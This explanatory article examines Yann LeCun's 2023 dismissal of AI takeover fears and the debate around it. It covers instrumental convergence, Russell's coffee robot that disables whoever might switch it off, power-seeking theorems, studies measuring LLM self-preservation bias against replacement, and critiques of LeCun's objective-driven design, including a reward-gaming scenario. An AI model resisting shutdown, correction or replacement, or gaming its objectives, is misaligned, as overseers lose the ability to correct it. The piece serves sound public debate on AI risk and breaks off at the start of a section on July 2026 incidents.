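# Yann LeCun's 2023 dismissal of AI takeover fears as "preposterously ridiculous"

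## What did LeCun say in June 2023, and what was he answering?

On 13 June 2023, Yann LeCun told reporters in Paris that the idea of a superintelligent AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. LeCun, a French computer scientist, was then chief AI scientist at Meta, the parent company of Facebook. He had helped develop neural networks, the mathematical models, loosely inspired by the brain, on which most current AI runs. His remark spread widely because it contradicted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Journalists often called the three men the "godfathers of AI". That spring, Hinton and Bengio had begun to warn of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of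 an equally permanent loss of humanity's future.

### The warnings of spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Both are large language models, or LLMs, which learn mainly by predicting text. Hinton told CBS that March that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less, according to Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. In May he left Google, where he had worked since 2013, so that he could speak freely. Much of what he told the New York Times concerned the near term (faked images, lost jobs, "bad actors"), but he also said that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. He had put the longer-term worry more starkly in an interview with MIT Technology Review, which Eleanor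 Pringle of Fortune quoted. He said that machines would become much more intelligent than people and asked, "How do we survive that?"

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, signed an open letter in March that called for a six-month pause on developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hinton did not sign it. In May Bengio told the Financial Times that people risked losing control of more advanced AI within the decade, Fortune (2023) reported. On 31 May the BBC ran a headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work. Pringle quoted him, from the same interview, as saying "You could say I feel lost". Bengio denies having made the statement in the headline to anyone. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had called the situation "challenging, emotionally speaking" for someone who had built a career on doing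 useful science. But he no longer felt sure that racing towards human-level AI, meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can, was good for humanity, and he had cut his estimate of its arrival from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years.

Both men also signed the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out that no leader from Meta did. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), the organisers kept the text to 22 words because the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might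 look like or how to stop it. Anyone rebutting the statement therefore had to choose which threat to argue against.

### What LeCun called ridiculous

Two weeks later Meta invited reporters to its Paris offices to see its latest research. The main exhibit was I-JEPA, a model that learns about images by predicting an abstract description of the hidden parts of a picture, whereas earlier models filled in the missing pixels. LeCun saw it as a first step towards machines with common sense, which he thought existing ones lacked. "Today AI and machine learning really sucks," he told the room, according to an AFP report published in The Star as *Meta guru says ChatGPT-style AI is out-of-date* (2023). The event took place on a Tuesday, the day before the European Parliament was to vote on its draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

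BBC News published Chris Vallance's report, "Meta scientist Yann LeCun says AI won't destroy jobs forever", on 15 June. In the body of the piece, LeCun uses "preposterously ridiculous" to describe the specific fear that someone will turn on a superintelligent system and it will take over the world "within minutes". But Vallance's opening lines apply the phrase to some experts' much broader fear that AI threatens humanity.

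Two other reporters at the event described what LeCun was dismissing. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported that he applied "just preposterous" to the scenario in which people stumble into creating a superintelligence that escapes their control before they notice. This version doesn't specify a timescale of minutes, but it still depends on people being caught by surprise. Heikkilä (2023), in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, her newsletter for MIT Technology Review, reported that the phrase referred to the idea that a superintelligent AI will take over the world, without mentioning how fast. She also quoted him mocking the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible harms people in the process. LeCun said people worry that such systems will "transform the universe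 into paper clips", and added, "That's just insane."

Vallance's account deserves the most weight on this point because he reported both the fear and LeCun's judgment of it in LeCun's own terms, while Heikkilä used her own words to describe what LeCun was dismissing. In all three accounts, it was the fear of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs against people's wishes. LeCun doesn't use the CAIS statement's phrase in any of them.

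Press reports mostly applied "preposterously ridiculous" to existential fears in general, not just to fears of a takeover. The headline of Taylor (2023), *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, said LeCun had ridiculed "an existential threat". The article contrasted his view with a poll of 119 chief executives, 42% of whom had said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* broadened the phrase in the same way, and TechSpot applied it to the "threat to humanity". A month later Taylor (2023) again applied it to existential concerns in general. ABC News came closer with "fear of an AI takeover", in a passage reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Verdict wrongly reported that LeCun was dismissing warnings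 of imminent human-level AI. He did think human-level AI was some way off, but he made that forecast without ridicule.

The broad version is a reasonably fair summary of his opinions. At the Viva Tech trade fair the next day, he said that people should not see an AI smarter than them as a threat, according to Neowin's *Generative AI still not as intelligent as a dog*. Three years later he was still calling extinction fears wrong, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). But the broad version is misleading as a quotation, because it turns a remark about the most extreme scenario into a reply to everything Hinton and Bengio had said.

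### Three claims about risk

At least three claims were in circulation that June, and a person can reject the first while accepting the other two.

LeCun used the words "preposterously ridiculous" to reject the claim of sudden takeover, which is that a new system could seize control within minutes or days of someone switching it on.

Eventual loss of control would happen more slowly, as people spend years building systems that they can no longer correct or stop. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, quoted in Business Insider, imagined a machine that had come to run society and the economy, and that nobody could turn off "any more than the S&P 500 could be shut down". Three weeks before the Paris event, Bengio had argued for this claim in steps in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Bengio reasoned that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle match human intelligence. A computer that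 learned as well as a person would soon surpass people, since it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read most of the internet. Engineers already know how to train systems that pursue goals, and such systems form their own subgoals. If a system's goals do not strictly include human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm whenever people compete with it or stand in its way. Each of these steps can be disputed, but none requires a takeover to happen in minutes.

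LeCun had not invented his target, since Bengio does discuss speed elsewhere. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written the same month, Bengio is most concerned about an algorithmic improvement that, once scaled up, yields "a major jump in intelligence". The people handling it would then have "something like dynamite in their hands". This is a sudden jump in what a system can do, which is well short of the system conquering the world the same day. Ridiculing that extreme scenario does not refute Bengio's more sober one.

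The remaining claim is the one in the CAIS statement, that extinction risk from AI deserves the priority governments give to pandemics and nuclear war. This is a judgement about odds and stakes, and it covers more than runaway machines. Bengio's simplest route to catastrophe is a person who deliberately tells a powerful AI to kill. He also proposed a way to put numbers on the whole thing. Assume no relevant change in regulation, and let P_A be the probability that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. Given that, P_B is the probability that someone orders such a system to do something catastrophic, and P_C the probability that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the probability that existing defences hold if either happens. The risk is then roughly

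P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

Suppose, for illustration, that P_A is 50%, P_B and P_C are 10% each, and P_D is 90%. The product is 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.1, or just under 1%. Someone could hold these fairly relaxed views, think a takeover within minutes is absurd, and still sign the CAIS statement.

Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, attacked this third claim. She told Heikkilä that a rational discussion of risk multiplies the probability of an outcome by its cost, and that the existential-risk camp had "essentially put an infinite cost on that outcome". Her arithmetic is right, because if the cost is infinite, any probability above zero outweighs every other concern, and the harms that AI does today drop out of the discussion. But the CAIS signatories had placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, whose costs are finite, and a sceptic can argue for a lower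 number at four separate points in Bengio's formula. Her objection still has some force against anyone who makes the cost so large that the probability hardly matters. The complaint about attention is separate, and it could be true even if the risk is real.

LeCun reportedly rejected the second claim too, and gave reasons. He said AI would not take over the world and called the fear that it would "a projection of human nature on machines". He argued that the drive to dominate comes from human evolution, and that intelligence alone does not bring it. He compared the demand for proof of safety with asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Progress would be gradual, he said, and people could always switch off the data centre that an AI ran in. If a design turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". He said less about the CAIS claim that day. His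 arguments concern machines that escape their makers' control, and they do not cover someone who builds a dangerous machine on purpose.

### What he conceded

LeCun conceded that there was "no question" machines would outsmart people, though Vallance reported this as years if not decades away. Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years overlaps with that. In July, Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, told a US Senate subcommittee that leading researchers, "including us three", had revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. The laureates therefore disagreed partly about dates, but mostly about whether people would stay in charge of such machines.

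He also told the audience in Paris that LLMs were unreliable and hard to control, and that people who called them unsafe were right. He said fears extrapolated from LLMs were misplaced, but this reassurance depended on his forecast that engineers would soon abandon LLMs for better designs.

Vallance reported that LeCun accepted rules for particular applications of AI. That spring, LeCun had said he was "all for regulating products that get in the hands of people" but saw no point in regulating research and development. He thought keeping research "under lock and key" would be a mistake. On jobs, the subject of the BBC headline, he predicted that AI would change work without permanently putting large numbers of people out of it.

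### The dispute over motives

LeCun and Pineau also explained the warnings as a way for some companies to shape the law. LeCun told Heikkilä that OpenAI was ahead for the moment, so its best move was "to slam the door behind you". OpenAI and Microsoft were then supporting proposals for agencies that would license the training of very large models. LeCun thought the companies behind such plans wanted to suppress open-source competitors and poorer start-ups. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made much the same accusation in an essay the week before. By October, LeCun was accusing Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

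Both reporters suggested at the time that LeCun's position suited Meta's commercial interests. Meta had been slower than its rivals to put generative AI into products, and Heikkilä came away thinking that it was counting on open models to catch up. Pineau said much the same when she explained that a company that shares its technology gets "to drive the way in which technology will then be done". Kahn thought it "probably no coincidence" that LeCun's employer supported open source. Meta had also recently been embarrassed when its language model LLaMA, released only to selected researchers, leaked online in full, and two US senators wrote to ask whether the company had behaved irresponsibly. Licensing rules for large models would have hurt Meta considerably.

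Both charges are plausible as accounts of corporate behaviour, but they fit the individuals badly. Hinton had just left Google. Bengio had once advised Microsoft, but he was the only one of the three who had never taken a job with a tech giant, as Fortune (2023) noted. LeCun had argued in Scientific American in 2019 that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover, well before ChatGPT or LLaMA gave Meta a reason to want that argument made. Financial interest was a good reason to check what both camps said in 2023, but it doesn't show that either was wrong, since a company can profit from a true warning or reassurance as easily as from a false one.

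## Is fear of an AI takeover a projection of human nature?

LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short 2019 essay for Scientific American. They wrote that humans evolved as social and often violent primates, for whom intelligence was a route to the top of the group, so people tend to assume that anything intelligent will want to be in charge. But they argued that intelligence is only the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which favoured instincts to survive and reproduce. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

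LeCun and Zador concluded from other intelligent animals that the urge to dominate correlates better with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight one another for mates. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador still expected AI to bring new weapons and job losses, and they imagined a world war fought by superintelligent robots, but they wrote that those robots would "remain under our command".

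The animals are decent evidence that a creature can be clever without wanting to rule, but they don't show whether a machine might seek control for some other reason. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who was then working on a mathematical theory of power-seeking, pointed out this gap in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. Even if evolution produces a survival instinct, that doesn't mean nothing else can. Turner did think the essay raised one good question: since people choose an AI's objective, why must it reward seeking power?

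LeCun addressed this question in a 2023 social media post, calling the equation of intelligence with dominance the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he expected AI to surpass people in every domain but people to stay in charge because they would set its goals. He compared this to an office, where leaders employ people cleverer than themselves, most of whom have no wish to replace them. Engineers would make AI like "the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". In another post, quoted by Futurism, he wrote that evolution had hardwired people for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants would have hardwired drives too. By then his case rested mainly on how AI would be designed. This is a better argument than the one about elephants, but it also requires him to show that engineers can install the drives they intend.

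Critics of the 2023 post replied that one party can dominate another without any urge to dominate, if the two want incompatible things and one is more capable. People who poison the ants in their kitchen have no instinct to rule over ants. In LeCun's office analogy, there is no such conflict, because the assistant wants nothing that the boss would refuse and so has no reason to take over. The critics are worried about an assistant whose aims differ slightly from the intended ones.

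### The 2019 exchange on Facebook

The chief reply to LeCun is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals lead an agent to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, because these help with almost any goal. This reply starts from his own premise that intelligence can serve almost any goal.

LeCun had to answer this thesis in September 2019, when he shared the essay on Facebook. Two records of the discussion survive: *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, on the forum LessWrong, and Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*. A commenter named Elliot Olds raised the subject, writing that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from making money.

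Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the field's most widely used textbooks, illustrated the point with a toy problem. The problem is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action changes the situation and may earn a reward. A robot earns its only reward by fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. However small the chance that the person interferes, the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, a result Russell called "a simple mathematical observation". He had not given the robot any hatred, ambition or survival instinct.

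Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers:

- The robot's interest in surviving disappears once the coffee arrives.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms in it.
- Only someone incompetent would leave no way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared.
- Physics limits any machine, and its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
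- A second machine, built solely to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources.

The last answer is the weakest, because the virus example shows only that a simple thing can sometimes defeat a clever one, not that it will do so "every time".

Zador then questioned whether pressing the button would be the best plan outside Russell's toy problem. People might retaliate or build protector robots, and a robot too powerful to care about that could put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that the button was optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. LeCun thought simple terms in the objective would prevent these problems. Cars without brakes would kill people, he wrote, "but why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He added that instrumental sub-goals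 drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, or else orangutans would try to dominate each other. Orangutans are weak evidence for this, since they are solitary and have little to gain by dominating each other.

The argument moved on to whether anyone can write a good enough objective. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many caveats to add each one explicitly, and that companies had strong incentives to sell AI before it was safe enough. Russell said that people were already building misaligned machines, such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which he took as evidence that people notice a bad objective and correct it. Russell thought the example supported his own view, because Facebook had billions of users, "and yet they put the wrong objective function into it". He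 proposed that people stop giving machines fixed objectives, because a machine that was uncertain what people wanted would have reason to leave alone anything whose value to them was unclear.

Bengio tried to mediate. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept even a 0.1% existential risk. Bengio thought people might well solve it but was not sure. When LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives of the others, Bengio pointed out that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased. He also worried that someone stupid or greedy for power might release a dangerous AI even if safeguards existed.

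LeCun ended by listing points on which he thought they might agree: nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity. Bengio replied that as systems grow more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

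### The coffee example in numbers

Russell's robot loses nothing by pressing the button, so even a tiny chance of being shut down justifies pressing it. A version in which pressing it has a downside is fairer to both sides. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 20% chance that someone switches it off first. Preventing the shutdown takes time and effort worth 0.05. The robot can expect 0.80 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.95 if it prevents the shutdown, so it prevents the shutdown. The designers can reverse this choice by adding a penalty above 0.15 to the objective for interfering with the switch. If the chance of shutdown is only 2%, leaving the switch alone yields 0.98, which is the better choice even without a penalty.

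In general, with V for the value of the task, p for the chance of shutdown, c for the cost of preventing it and λ for the penalty, the robot interferes when

pV > c + λ.

Russell is right that the incentive to avoid shutdown comes from the task itself and requires no drive to survive or dominate. This refutes the claim that only creatures shaped by evolution could have a reason to resist shutdown. LeCun is right that the incentive is finite and that designers can outweigh it. Sometimes it is too small to matter even if they don't.

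The penalty has to grow with the value of the task. If the robot's task is worth 1,000, and the 20% risk and the other numbers stay the same, the penalty must exceed 199.95. But designers can't simply make the penalty enormous to be safe. If the coffee robot faces a penalty of 1,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bumping the switch by accident, its expected loss is 1, the full value of the coffee, so it stays where it is.

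A harder problem is that designers can't penalise a plan they haven't thought of. Suppose they set a penalty of 0.20 for disabling the person, so that this plan yields 0.75, less than the 0.80 from leaving the switch alone. But suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door, which keeps everyone away from the switch and lowers the yield by 0.06. No one has penalised locking doors, so this plan yields 0.94 and the robot chooses it. Zador's forcefield, which he came up with while arguing that the robot was harmless, is a plan of this kind.

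LeCun accepts that designers cannot foresee everything, so he proposes correcting the objective afterwards. This works well for most machines, but a robot that pursues only its present objective would achieve less of it if someone changed that objective, much as it would if someone switched the robot off. The inequality above then applies to corrections as well, so the designers must penalise every way of resisting correction before they find out what else they missed.

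A month after the exchange, the LessWrong post *Fetch The Coffee!* offered a better defence of LeCun than his own. It argued that a robot would have to understand far more than coffee to cause a catastrophe. Such a robot would understand ordinary requests, and so would know without specific programming that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to avoid spills or travel by way of Timbuktu. It would be odd if the same general understanding failed only on whether it may kill someone on the way. Some safeguards might therefore come with general intelligence. Commenters replied that a machine can know what people want and still pursue something else. One of them imagined a computer terminal that, according to a mathematical proof, will probably explode if someone types at random. Promising not to type at random gives little protection unless the typist knows what triggers the explosion.

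### How likely is power-seeking?

Turner found the Facebook debate confused on both sides. Russell had shown that disabling the person was optimal in one problem he had made up, and LeCun had answered that nobody would build that machine. In Turner's view, they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that an AI learns to seek it, given a particular environment and what people believe about the objectives an AI might have. Zador came closest when he guessed that killing everyone would almost never be the best plan, but he offered no way to work this out.

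In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved theorems that bear on the first version of the question. In a simple case, an agent can end up in one of three permanent states. Shutting down leads to one of them, while staying on leaves the other two open. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these states, and shutting down is the best choice in only two of them. In larger problems too, most ways of shuffling the rewards favour keeping options open.

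The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such counting predicts much. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. By the same theorem, most rearrangements of the agent's rewards now favour entering that network. So either engineers can remove the danger by building such a network, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Training also doesn't rearrange rewards at random. Most rearrangements of Thorstad's own values would have him rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but he doesn't think he came close to having such values.

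Thorstad also distinguishes between power being useful to an agent, the agent pursuing it, and the agent pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. This is a good objection to inferring extinction directly from Russell's robot. It is less reassuring about AI, because Thorstad is restrained by his decent values, and LeCun and Russell were arguing about whether engineers can reliably give a machine such values.

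Other philosophers have also found the thesis weaker than its reputation suggests. In a passage that appears in *The Veto Variable* (2026), J. Dmitri Gallow concluded that people should give an agent with randomly chosen desires no better than even odds of making choices that promote its own survival. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but little predictive value, because it is often impossible to tell which option brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. He finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which matters here because a superintelligence is the most likely agent to have that chance.

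Turner later added a warning to his review. He now considers it a mistake to treat a reward as the goal of the system trained with it. Rewards strengthen some patterns of behaviour during training, but they do not necessarily become what the finished system pursues. This weakens Russell's robot as a picture of real AI, because training may never produce a system that only maximises coffee. It weakens LeCun's remedy just as much, because penalising a behaviour in training may not give the finished system the goal of avoiding it.

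### What trained models have done

In 2019, LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that arguing about the dangers of autonomous machines was like arguing about the sex of angels. LLMs now act as agents, and researchers can test them.

Asking a model about its intentions is a poor test. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave good moral reasons, but a model can learn to give the right answers without acting on them. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores slightly better. Each model faced each scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed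 replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but replacing it when it played the new one. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models.

A neutral version of the test, in which the model judged as an outsider, suggested that most of the distortion came from casting the model as the system facing replacement. In one pair of related models, the rate rose when the researchers described the new system as a competitor and fell when they called it a fine-tuned version of the old one. But the test measures choices, not motives, and a model told to play a part may argue for it as a lawyer would for a client. A low score also does not prove good judgement, since in a more realistic test Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced even by models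 with weaker results. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that scale does not make the bias inevitable and that developers can reduce it.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the same 76 tasks at 16 points in its training. The tasks covered subjects such as shutdown and deception, and a second AI judged whether the answers contained instrumental reasoning. Alparslan and colleagues focused on reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for correct answers, because instrumental sub-goals should appear there if pursuing an objective produces them. Before preference training and reinforcement learning, 19 answers contained instrumental reasoning. The number rose to 35 early in reinforcement learning and then fell to 9 by the end, so more optimisation did not steadily produce more of this reasoning.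 The test is small, and at the peak two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers. The researchers also stress that an answer containing instrumental reasoning does not establish that the model has a matching internal goal.

None of these models evolved, so the results count against the strong form of LeCun's argument, that self-preserving behaviour needs an evolutionary history. They are compatible with a weaker form, that LLMs may be repeating what they learned from human writing, which is full of people defending their positions and machines resisting shutdown. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter makes a recent version of the projection argument, contending that tales of AI with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. She may be right about where the behaviour comes from, but an AI that imitates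 people in this way would still resist replacement, and LeCun said machines would not inherit this part of human nature unless someone chose to build it in.

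## Can advanced AI be made safe step by step, as jet engines were?

The tests of trained models suggest that AI systems can end up with aims nobody intended. LeCun's second defence is that engineers will find and fix such faults while the systems are still weak, much as they did with jet engines. He also has a design in mind that he thinks would make AI easier to control.

### The turbojet analogy

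LeCun argued that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, yet turbojets became safe anyway. Kahn reported that LeCun, the son of an aeronautical engineer, marvelled that a couple of hundred people can now cross an ocean "in complete safety" at near the speed of sound. He suggested that Hinton and Bengio assumed nobody could build a safe superintelligence because they could not imagine one themselves. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about a talk he gave at MIT that July, quotes him as expecting AI to become safe through "a process of iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did.

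He expanded on this in a later interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said people who think a new superintelligence would immediately escape are imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand passengers on board. Real airliners took decades of fine tuning. Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but it takes expertise to build one that doesn't, so LeCun is unimpressed by people who only describe how AI might fail.

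TIME's editors added a note to this answer saying that the trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. The aviation industry survived those accidents, and engineers learned from them. When an engine fails on a test stand, engineers can see the failure, little beyond the stand is damaged, and they can build another engine. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to try again, so LeCun's method works only if AI's early failures are small, noticeable and similar enough to later ones for people to learn from them. One reason to doubt this is that an AI, unlike an engine, may behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. Another is that an AI can act on any computer it can reach.

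The choice of example matters too. Hydrogen airships were also carrying passengers in 1930, and their makers gave up on them within the decade. Someone in 1930 could not have known whether jet engines or hydrogen airships would become safe, and LeCun is in a similar position with AI. He told TIME that engineers had not begun to solve the safety problem because nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. If so, it was too early either for Hinton and Bengio to conclude that AI would be dangerous or for LeCun to call their fears preposterous.

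### Rats before people

LeCun expects progress to be gradual, and Verdict reported his prediction that AI would match a rat's brain before a human's. If he is right, developers would first see dangerous tendencies in systems too weak to do much harm. A rat-level system that tried to prevent its own shutdown would do it badly, and its makers could work out why it tried before building anything more capable. There would also be many systems of similar strength, so a new one could not easily overpower the rest. This is a good argument against sudden takeover, which requires one system to get far ahead of all others before anyone reacts.

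The step-by-step argument is much weaker against a slow loss of control. In that scenario, each system is only a little better than the last, and each company gains a little by handing it a few more decisions. After twenty years, nobody may remember how to run the power grid without AI, even though there was never an obvious moment to stop. Gradual progress gives people time to respond, but it can also make them complacent. A series of harmless systems is a good reason to trust the next one only if it is much like the earlier ones.

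### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's confidence rests partly on his own design. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set it out in what he called a position paper expressing a vision, and LeCun (2023) used the name "objective-driven AI" for such systems in his slides for the MIT talk. An LLM produces its answer piece by piece, and safety training makes bad answers less likely without ruling them out. LeCun's system would instead search for a plan and check its predicted results before acting. One cycle goes roughly like this:

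1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, s[0], from the system's sensors.
2. An actor module proposes a series of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. A world model predicts the state that each action would lead to: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. A cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores. A high total means a bad plan.
5. The actor changes the plan to lower the total, repeating the simulation as often as necessary.
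6. The system carries out the first action or first few actions, stores what happened in memory for later learning, and starts again.

The cost of a state has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers build in and learning cannot alter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives damage to the system and violations of hard-coded rules as examples of what it might penalise. TC is the "critic", which learns to predict future intrinsic costs so that the system does not have to simulate everything far ahead. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost fixed so that the system's behaviour cannot drift.

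Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a busy warehouse and picks the route with the fewest penalty points. The direct route gets 3 points for time and 5 for the danger of hitting someone, or 8 in total. The long way round gets 6 for time and none for danger, so the robot takes it, although nobody programmed that detour. One attraction of the design is that engineers specify what matters and the robot works out how to respect it in each new place.

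But the guardrails in the paper are weaker than the ones LeCun later described. He told TIME that a system with hard-wired objectives could not, "by construction", produce an output that violated them. In the paper, he adds up weighted cost terms, and another module, the configurator, can change the weights from task to task. If the configurator halves the weight on danger, the direct route has a total cost of only 5.5 and the robot drives through the crowd. A strict constraint would forbid that route however much time it saved. Even a strict constraint applies only to what the robot predicts, so if its world model doesn't predict that a worker will step out from behind a shelf, the direct route has a predicted cost of 3 and passes the check. The paper also includes a faster mode in which the system acts from trained habit, without first using the world model or the cost module. Engineers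 could fix some of these weaknesses, for instance by checking habitual actions too. Meta AI acknowledged that much of the design was unresolved, including how to build and train the configurator.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, raised the more basic objection that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. Alignment here means getting an AI to pursue what people want it to pursue. Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work, and sees some value in a design where the locations of the world model and critic are known. But LeCun's list of possible built-in drives includes hunger, pain and curiosity, and Byrnes thinks all three would give a machine reasons to seek control. For example, a robot that dislikes a low battery is better off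 if it can recharge without anyone's permission. Dropping these drives would not be enough. The machine may need curiosity to learn, and because of instrumental convergence, even the goal of designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives.

The paper also mentions kinder drives, such as pleasure at other people's joy. Byrnes tried to work out how an engineer would build one. People could label video frames according to whether nearby humans were happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to predict those labels, then freeze it inside the cost module. The robot could then score almost perfectly by strapping people into beds and giving them endless heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. Byrnes does not claim that this is inevitable, but he worries that a planner searches for whatever scores best, including strange situations that the labellers never saw,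 and that the critic can misjudge unfamiliar plans in the same way.

A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module receives the system's internal description of the world, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce one of the problems. But people would then have to label internal descriptions that they may not understand, and he did not see how a fixed cost module could keep working as those descriptions changed with learning. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply to Byrnes, suggests design changes that might help. Another commenter proposed slowing the world model's learning until people could keep up with it, perhaps so much that the model changed little in five years. A company would probably not accept this while its rivals' systems learned faster.

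LeCun addressed the difficulty in general terms, telling TIME that designing guardrails is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because most people already have decent values that laws don't have to supply. Legislators also spend much of their time closing loopholes, and a planner that always looks for the easiest way to its goal would be very good at finding them.

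Byrnes also thinks LeCun has the order of work wrong. If researchers solve everything except the built-in drives, they will know how to build a capable machine that doesn't care about people before they know how to build one that does. He complained that LeCun's public statements gave the impression that he opposed work on this problem. That seems a little unfair, since in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* LeCun agreed with the computer scientist Andrew Ng that doubling down on safety and alignment was more constructive than a blanket pause. But the point about order does weaken the turbojet analogy. When Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, he had a design on paper but no working engine. LeCun's own proposal was at roughly the same stage in 2022, and critics could already examine it for faults, as Byrnes did.

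### The incidents of July 2026

In Paris, LeCun was confident that people were "not stupid enough" to give enormous power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). But in July 2026, AI agents caused trouble during such tests.

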